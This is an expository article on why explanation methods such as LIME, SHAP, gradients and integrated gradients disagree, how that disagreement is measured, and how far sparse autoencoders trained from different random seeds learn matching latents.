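# Disagreement among explanation methods and among sparse autoencoder runs, and what agreement shows

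## What explanation methods and sparse autoencoders produce

Explanation methods are procedures for describing how a trained machine-learning model reaches its outputs. Attribution methods, the older family, score each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a loan form, for its contribution to a single prediction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a network's internal activity into a long list of directions, each of which may stand for a concept.

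Explanation methods often contradict each other, and so do sparse autoencoder runs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), a data scientist describes two explanations of the same loan denial that disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. The lender has no correct answer to check them against, because the true importance of the input features is typically unavailable for models in real use, as Krishna and colleagues point out. If one explanation looks odd, the oddity may come from the model or from the method, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports no empirical test that could tell the two apart. What the lender can conclude from the conflict depends first on what each method computes.

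### Attribution methods

The output under study, such as a classifier's score for one class, is $f(x)$, and the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, where the $i$-th number is the contribution of the input feature $x_i$ to $f(x)$. Sundararajan and colleagues define attributions relative to a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents absence. They reason that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for text models.

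The simplest method is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount. It needs no baseline. Its known weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output.

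Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value of the input feature:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ this equals $w_i x_i$, the amount that $x_i$ adds to the total. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a side effect of the multiplication with a black ball on a white background. If the image format encodes black as zero, the product is zero at every black pixel, so the ball never shows up on the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

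SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The SmoothGrad paper reports that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person, so it treats a local average of the gradient as more meaningful than the value at any one point. In the paper's tests, averaging more than about 50 samples changed the maps little.

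Integrated gradients deals with saturation by another route. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the saturated example with baseline 0, $x$ receives the full credit of 1. The black ball's pixels still receive no credit when the baseline is a black image, since $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel.

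Occlusion removes one input feature at a time and records the drop in the output,

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a baseline value, commonly zero.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model near $x$ with a small linear model and reads the scores off its weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first recast the input as parts that can be present or absent: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME then draws random masks $m$, where $m_i = 1$ keeps part $i$ and $m_i = 0$ removes it, runs the model on each masked input $x_m$, and solves

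$$\min_{w} \sum_{m} \pi(m) \Big( f(x_m) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_i \Big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(m) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks with the distance $D$ between the masked input and the original, so nearby samples count for more. The user chooses the width $\sigma$ and the maximum number of parts that may have a non-zero weight in the explanation. The method also needs a definition of "absent", which serves as the baseline. A missing word has a count of zero, and a missing patch turns grey.

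Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the input features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ input features. In words: introduce the input features one after another, note how much the output moves when $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. The exact sum needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as generally infeasible beyond about 20 input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the same numbers come out of a LIME-style regression if one drops the cap on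 non-zero weights and changes the weighting to

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|m|}\,|m|\,(d-|m|)},$$

where $|m|$ is the number of parts that the mask keeps. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything absent. This is KernelSHAP. In practice it fits the regression to a random sample of masks, and it fills in the absent input features with values from a reference dataset or with their averages.

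The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ illustrates the differences. At the input $(2, 3)$, its output is 6. We use zero as the baseline for methods that need one.

| Method | Baseline | Random sampling | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | none | 3, 2 |
| SmoothGrad | none | Gaussian noise | 3, 2 on average |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | none | 6, 6 |
| Occlusion | value for the removed input feature | none | 6, 6 |
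| Integrated gradients | start of the path | none | 3, 3 |
| KernelSHAP | values for absent input features | masks | 3, 3 |
| LIME | values for absent parts | masks | equal, between 3 and 6 depending on $\sigma$ |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, while every other method except SmoothGrad ranks them equally. Occlusion assigns a total of 12 units of credit for an output of 6, because removing either factor reduces the product to zero. The cause is the interaction, the part of a function that depends on two or more inputs jointly and cannot be split into one-input terms.

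Without interactions, the results are simpler but still differ between methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that for a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights $w_i$, while the other five methods return $w_i x_i$. So even in a model simple enough to interpret directly, an input feature with a large weight and a value near zero ranks high by the gradient and near the bottom by occlusion.

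### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activations. The entries of this vector are called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers could not interpret them one at a time, as they had first hoped. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

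It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ with $n$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $a$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it is active, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The word "feature" means something else in this literature than in the attribution literature: the concept that a latent may represent. People usually work out the concept by looking at the texts on which the latent is active. Training minimises a loss that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in the general form

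$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z),$$

sometimes with an auxiliary term, for instance one that revives latents which have stopped firing. The first part is the reconstruction error, and $\mathcal{S}$ penalises vectors $z$ that are not sparse. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to meaning. The hope is that sparsity alone will push the latents towards something a person can name.

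The common variants differ in how they keep $z$ sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$, and uses the L1 penalty $\mathcal{S}(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$, which charges for the total amount of activation.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent.

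Every comparison of SAEs involves two further choices, the seed and the dictionary size. The seed determines the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed between runs and fed every SAE the same data in the same order, so any difference in the result comes from the initial weights. The dictionary size $m$ is the number of latents, which the experimenter chooses. For a single layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of several sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents.

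Neither choice would matter much if SAEs produced what many researchers wanted from them, a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose trace this ambition to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wished to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With such a list, one might be able to verify a safety property, for example that a model will never lie, by checking every feature that could bear on it. Leask and colleagues say the list would have to be unique, with no rival version; complete, with nothing missing; and atomic, with no entry that breaks down into smaller ones. They call units with all three properties canonical. Earlier work had conjectured that an SAE would find the "true features" once its dictionary was large enough. If so, two runs from different seeds should produce the same list, so the conjecture can be tested without knowing the true features.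 A mismatch is evidence against the conjecture, but a match is harder to interpret because two runs of one procedure could share a mistake.

### Matching latents before comparing them

Two attributions of one loan decision are easy to compare because both score the same input features, such as income. SAE latents have no shared labels across runs. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by imagining a trained SAE whose encoder rows are shuffled, with the decoder columns shuffled to match. The new SAE computes the same function with the same features, but an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights would make the two SAEs look unrelated. Latent 12 in one run doesn't necessarily correspond to latent 12 in another, so a researcher has to pair up the latents before comparing them.

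The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Length drops out of the formula. One can apply it to encoder vectors or to decoder vectors.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other. The average of these similarities, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, is the score for the pair of SAEs. The method is quick and works for dictionaries of different sizes, but it can match several latents to the same partner. One-to-one matching instead gives every latent in the first SAE its own partner in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without checking all possible pairings, which would be infeasible for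 a dictionary of 32,000 latents.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can give different results. Suppose latents $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one run have similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 to latent $b_1$ in another run, but only 0.30 and 0.20 to latent $b_2$. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with $b_1$, so both appear well matched. One-to-one matching maximizes total similarity, so it pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because $0.30 + 0.90$ is greater than $0.95 + 0.20$. This leaves $a_1$ with a similarity of only 0.30 to its match. Which result is fairer depends on whether $a_1$ and $a_2$ are duplicates of one feature or two features that happen to be close together.

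Paulo and Belrose use a strict version of the one-to-one rule. They match latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both similarities are at least 0.7. The choice of method mattered little on their SAEs, where nearest-neighbour matching gave nearly the same fraction of shared features. The threshold is a convention. Leask and colleagues, who used nearest neighbours to sort the latents of larger SAEs into new and familiar ones, set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 SAEs and at 0.4 for Gemma 2 SAEs after exploratory analysis. A percentage of shared features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule and threshold.

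### What "disagreement" covers

The word covers three situations that call for different responses.

Two methods sometimes measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while occlusion measures the effect of removing a feature. Changing the baseline also changes what a single method measures. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each variable half the credit. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the same at both ends and cannot have caused the rise. Both results are correct, and no further evidence about the model could decide between them. The user has to decide which comparison matters, such as whether to compare an applicant with one who has nothing or with one who differs only in income.

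Two methods can also produce different results for the same question. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". The distinction between different questions and different answers is not sharp, because one could treat the straight path used by integrated gradients, or the averaging over feature orders used by Shapley values, as part of the question.

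Disagreement is clearer evidence of error when two procedures estimate the same defined quantity. Lundberg and Lee define a model's output when some input features are absent as its expected output given the features that are present. They then approximate this expectation by assuming that the features are independent. If income and loan size rise together in the data, this assumption means running the model on very low incomes paired with very large loans. If an estimate that accounts for the correlation differs, at least one of the two estimates is wrong about the expectation Lundberg and Lee defined.

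Finally, a single method may give different results between runs on the same model and input. LIME, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP all draw random samples, so a second run can produce different scores and sometimes a different ranking. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant samples carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats LIME's sampling and fitting as sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More computation can reduce the variation between runs. For example, when Shapley values are estimated from random orderings, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so users can make it as small as they like by sampling more.

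SAEs also vary between runs, depending on the random seed, but averaging does not solve this as it can for LIME. LIME's samples all help estimate one set of weights, whereas two SAE runs produce two separate lists of latents. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents in each list had no close counterpart in the other. Some of these unmatched latents were interpretable, so the lists do not necessarily conflict, and each run may have found part of a longer list. However, they cannot both be the only complete list.

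## How often attribution methods disagree, and how practitioners respond

Comparing two attributions requires no matching step, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a disagreement, because the scores can differ in order, in sign or only in exact value. Krishna and colleagues (2022; revised journal version 2024), who coined the term "disagreement problem", began by interviewing 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 88% said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 84% said they often run into disagreement.

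### Six ways to score agreement

The interviewees described disagreement mainly as a difference in which input features top each list, in their order, or in their signs. They also mentioned the relative order of input features that mattered to them, such as salary and credit score. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports a similar focus on the top of the list among 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, all of whom said in interviews that they concentrate on the top 5 to 8 input features.

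Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions into six metrics. Suppose two methods explain one loan denial as follows, where a positive score means that the input feature pushed towards denial:

| Input feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.50 | −0.60 |
| Income | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Debt | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Savings | −0.05 | −0.20 |

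Four of the metrics use only the $k$ input features with the largest scores, regardless of sign. The simplest is feature agreement. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top-$k$ input features, it equals

$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}.$$

With $k = 3$, both sets contain bankruptcy, income and debt, so feature agreement is $3/3 = 1$.

The other two metrics compare the order of all the input features, or of any selection that the user cares about. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

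$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of input features and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. In the example, bankruptcy comes first in both explanations and the other four input features each move by one place, so the rank correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

| Metric | Definition | Score in the example |
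|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both explanations contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both contain in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both contain in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient | 0.8 |
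| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of input features that both put in the same order | 0.8 |

The same pair of explanations can thus score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. A and B both rank the bankruptcy first but give it opposite signs, and an applicant would probably care about that difference more than anything else in the table. Four of the six metrics do not detect it because they ignore signs.

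### Results on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues then applied the metrics to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used four datasets and six kinds of model.

| Data | Models | Test cases | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | Logistic regression, random forest, gradient-boosted trees, neural network | 1,198 | 7 |
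| German Credit, loan applications | The same four | 200 | 20 |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | LSTM, a recurrent neural network | 7,600 | Words |
| PASCAL VOC, photographs | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 1,449 | Pixels or patches |

The tree-based models have no gradients, so the researchers could explain them only with LIME and KernelSHAP. For methods that require a set number of samples or steps, they either increased that number until the scores stopped changing much or set it well above the recommended value. Random sampling therefore probably accounts for little of the disagreement they found.

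On COMPAS, where the models predicted whether a commercial tool would rate a defendant as high risk, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. In those cases, the input features that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking. The averages were less extreme. Pairwise rank agreement and feature agreement were somewhat higher than the other metrics, but feature agreement is almost uninformative here because the researchers compared the top 5 of 7 input features, and any two such sets share at least 3. Two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, close to the 0.75 threshold below which Krishna and colleagues consider a disagreement non-trivial.

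Rank agreement is more revealing, since two random rankings of seven input features would score only 0.14 on average. That baseline is the same at every $k$, but the measured rank agreement fell as the researchers increased $k$, so the methods agreed more often about the first positions than about later ones. A practitioner who reads only the top one or two entries will see fewer contradictions than one who reads the top five.

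The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, across models, metrics and values of $k$ on the COMPAS data. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and integrated gradients, consistently disagreed. The same division appears in linear models.

Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate with simple explanations, so the methods have more room to err in different ways. If disagreement depends on the model, training may also be able to reduce it, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this approach.

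Methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. The researchers suggest this may be because German Credit has more input features, and two longer rankings are less likely to match by chance. A follow-up test gave this idea limited support. When the researchers added two datasets, the larger with 128 input features, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement did not change drastically for most pairs of methods. Only LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed noticeably more with the other methods on the largest dataset.

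The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. On AG News, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1, meaning they placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Random rankings of about 44 words would score about 0.02, so the methods shared some information. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input, compared with 0.25 for random lists of that length. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.113.

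On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of each photograph, and their rank correlation was about 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is what two unrelated rankings would give. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the size of the image parts may affect disagreement. That is plausible, but the type of method changed along with the size of the parts. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear regression to masked copies of the image, so they might agree on patches because the methods are similar. Adding up the pixel scores within each patch and then comparing all six methods would help to separate the two explanations.

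Measured disagreement also depends on how strict the metric is. Agreement on COMPAS rose when the researchers gave partial credit to input features whose ranks differed by a place or two. A claim such as "explanation methods disagree 90% of the time" therefore means little without the metric, the value of $k$ and the score that random rankings would get.

### The dispute over attention weights

Language researchers had already begun using agreement between methods for a second purpose, to test whether a new method works. The argument began with attention, a component of many language models that weights each word as the model combines information from a text. The weights look like importance scores and require no extra computation. In 2019 Jain and Wallace compared them with gradient times input and with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion. They found weak correlations and concluded that attention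 is not explanation.

Other researchers accepted agreement with established attribution methods as a test of attention weights and tried to increase that agreement. In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues changed how a recurrent network was trained so that its attention weights correlated better with integrated gradients. Several papers presented such gains as evidence of greater faithfulness. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and asked whether the established methods agreed with one another.

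They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards through the network, layer by layer, relative to a baseline. The models were a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They explained the models' predictions on 500 examples from each of five test sets. Two sets contained film reviews, and three contained pairs of texts whose relation the model had to judge, for instance whether one sentence contradicts another.

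The measure was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a pairwise rank agreement of $p$ corresponds to $\tau = 2p - 1$. Neely and colleagues reported these averages:

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Established methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Established methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

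On DistilBERT, the established methods ranked only about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed with attention slightly more than with one another. Rejecting attention because it correlates weakly with other methods would therefore mean rejecting LIME and integrated gradients on this model too.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT show most clearly how much agreement depends on the model. On short film reviews, the two methods had a $\tau$ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Someone who had tested them only on the BiLSTM could have concluded that they were interchangeable.

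Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant out of the averages because the similarity of the algorithms biases the agreement. For example, Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and the two reached a $\tau$ of 0.97 on the BiLSTM for short film reviews. The same precaution applies to counting how many methods support an explanation, since two versions of one procedure tend to agree even when the procedure is wrong.

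Neely and colleagues argue from these results that practitioners should stop grading methods by agreement unless they have a true ranking to compare with. The practice assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that methods closer to it are better. But a ranking captures only a narrow part of what a model does, and several rankings might capture it equally well. For example, if two words contradict each other, it is hard to say which matters more. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about using rank correlation to test attention, again after finding low correlations that were lowest for a transformer. In two of its sample texts, the average $\tau$ across all methods was 0.01 and 0.05.

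This argument convincingly shows that low agreement with LIME cannot count against attention when LIME has low agreement with everything else. Its broader claim, that many rankings are equally faithful, is harder to establish. Agreement would be just as low if most of the methods failed on transformers, and comparing the methods with one another cannot show which explanation is correct. The results remove one piece of evidence against attention as an explanation, but they don't show that it is a valid one.

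### Models that generate text

A classifier produces one score per class, so researchers can use every attribution method to explain the same number. When a model writes text, it produces a long series of words, and researchers have to choose what to explain before they can compare methods.

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied LIME, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and attention to two news summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, using 500 articles for each. They summed the word scores in each sentence and compared how the methods ranked the sentences. For the BBC articles that BART summarised, pairwise rank agreement was 0.75 between attention and DeepLIFT but 0.54 between LIME and attention, barely above the 0.5 that random orderings would give. LIME and attention disagreed this much even though there are far fewer sentences to rank than words.

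These models are much smaller than the chatbots in use today, and researchers have not settled how to compare explanation methods on chatbots. Sarpong and Commey point out that one can explain the score of a single word, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct, and that the choice affects the result. One must also decide how finely to divide the input. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because integrated gradients needs many passes through the model for each explanation.

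*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes two accurate attributions that are easy to confuse, local next-token attribution and prompt-conditioned attribution. A chatbot predicts each new word from the user's prompt and the words it has already written. Local next-token attribution divides credit for the new word between the prompt and those earlier words. Prompt-conditioned attribution holds the earlier words fixed and gives credit only to the prompt.

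Suppose a chatbot summarises a document and gets a date wrong. Local next-token attribution might assign most of the credit to the words "was founded in", which the chatbot had just written. Prompt-conditioned attribution has to assign all of it to the source document and the instructions. The rankings would be very different, but both could be accurate. The paper warns against reading the first kind of result as the second. An engineer who did so could conclude that the document had little influence on the date, and might then try to fix the wrong thing.

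### When low agreement reveals an error

None of the comparisons above had a known correct explanation to check against, so low agreement proves an error only where the methods measured the same thing, and often they did not. The rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad does not show that either was miscalculated, since only integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline. A single method can also give conflicting explanations for different cases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) describes if-then rules that are each valid for their own case but contradict each other where the areas they cover overlap.

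The results for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are more troubling because Neely and colleagues describe both as approximations of Shapley values, yet the average $\tau$ between them was only 0.28 across the two models. The researchers conclude only that the methods are not interchangeable. But if both methods used the same baseline and the same target, it seems that at least one of them approximates the Shapley values poorly.

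Two correct answers can also mislead a person. Software often gives the output of very different methods the same label, such as "feature importance". If two methods produce conflicting lists and a loan officer reads both as the reasons for a denial, the officer will draw a false conclusion from at least one of them, even though each method computed what it was designed to compute. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the mistake lies in the label or in the officer's interpretation.

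### How practitioners choose between explanations

To find out how people handle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions on COMPAS and was told to assume that the high-risk prediction was correct. For each pair, participants said how much the two explanations agreed and, unless they agreed completely, which one to rely on. They could also answer "it depends".

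In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the cases, so this figure does not estimate how often people encounter disagreement in their work. The paper describes the selection inconsistently. According to the main text, the researchers chose explanations with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

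When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Their choices among the methods were far from even: they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- In 33% of cases they considered one method better in general, because of its theory, its stability or the date of its paper.
- In 32% they chose the explanation that fitted their intuition.
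- In 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

Participants from companies appealed to theory more often than those from universities (42% against 25%), and less often to intuition (26% against 40%).

Very little of this is evidence about the model being explained. A newer paper or a stronger theorem might be a reason to prefer a method in general, but it does not show that the method has described this neural network correctly. Choosing by intuition is riskier, because people use explanations partly to discover when a model relies on something it should not, and an explanation that reveals this will often look wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Another user might have dismissed the same explanation as implausible.

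One participant who answered "it depends" raised the issue of whether the methods address the same question. This person wrote that the choice depended on whether one wanted a comparison with some baseline individual or an account of the model's immediate local behaviour. Others who gave this answer wanted more information, to consult an expert or to combine the two explanations, and some did not know what to do.

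The researchers also asked participants about their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered (74%) said they encounter disagreement between explanations. Three of the other five had not really paid attention to the issue. Of the 14, half settled disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and another 36% had no clear way to settle them. In their conclusion, Krishna and colleagues highlight these two groups together as 86% of respondents in the online study, but the figure is 12 of the 14 who encounter disagreement. The participants came from explainable-AI groups and related mailing lists, so they probably knew more about these methods than the average user, and a broader sample might be no better at settling disagreements. But a percentage based on 14 people is too imprecise to rely on heavily.

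### Faithfulness metrics disagree as well

The remaining two of the 14 practitioners proposed measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model. This is the most principled answer, but it requires a measure of faithfulness, and researchers have developed several that can give conflicting results.

Two widely used measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when one removes the top-ranked input features, so a faithful explanation should score high. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those features, so a faithful explanation should score low. The two measures can disagree when features interact. For example, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, and an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first. Removing $x_1$ reduces the output from 1 to 0, which is a perfect score for comprehensiveness.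 Keeping only $x_1$ also reduces it to 0, which is the worst score for sufficiency. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the same input, either variable alone keeps the output at 1, so the same explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency and the worst score for comprehensiveness.

Comparisons on trained models have found such conflicts in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 paper, examined metrics for explanations of classifiers on tabular data and found that they disagree, which leaves a user who wants to choose a method about where they started. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports the same problem and proposes a way to rank the metrics themselves. It defines the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

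$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$, given that $u$ really is more faithful.

It is hard to know when $u$ is more faithful because, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) observes, nobody has access to the true reasons for a model's prediction. The comparative study avoided this problem by treating randomly generated explanations as unfaithful and the output of real methods as faithful. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on this test than the other metrics. But the test only requires a metric to distinguish real methods from random noise. A practitioner choosing between LIME and integrated gradients needs a metric that can rank two real methods, and success against noise is weak evidence that it can.

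Metrics for the explanations that chatbots give in words also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to the explanations that four language models gave on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% of the cases for Mistral-7B, 54% for Llama-70B, and 48% on average across the four models. Two tests that each passed half of the explanations at random would disagree 50% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from one test being more lenient, since on average it passed 104 explanations that the other failed and failed 46 that the other passed.

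*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that most of this disagreement comes from different views of what faithfulness requires in a particular setting, rather than from measurement error that better metrics will remove. People can hold these different views even when they agree that an explanation should be faithful and agree on what kind of evidence bears on faithfulness. The paper's example is adverse action notices, which tell applicants why a lender turned them down. "Be faithful to the model" does not specify whether the notice should compare the applicant with the average customer, with successful applicants or with someone who has no credit history, and a metric cannot produce a score without some comparison. Once the lender has chosen one, different metrics may still approximate it differently, but they are estimating the same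 thing, so checking whether their results converge becomes a reasonable test.

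## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds

Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things. That explanation is not available for two SAE runs that differ only in their seed.

Paulo and Belrose made this comparison on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, using 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and 42% of the latents met this strict rule.

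The similarities fell into two clusters. They averaged 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 for the rest. Most latents were therefore paired with either a close counterpart or an unrelated latent, so the 42% figure depends less on the exact threshold than it would if the similarities were spread evenly.

Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30% of their 131,000 latents. Their dictionaries were also larger, so the drop cannot be attributed to model size alone.

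Seven more runs on Pythia showed that some latents reappear more consistently than others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have no counterpart in any of eight other runs. If every latent reappeared either always or never, the figure would be 58%. Paulo and Belrose found about 35%, which is nearer the second figure, so some latents must reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

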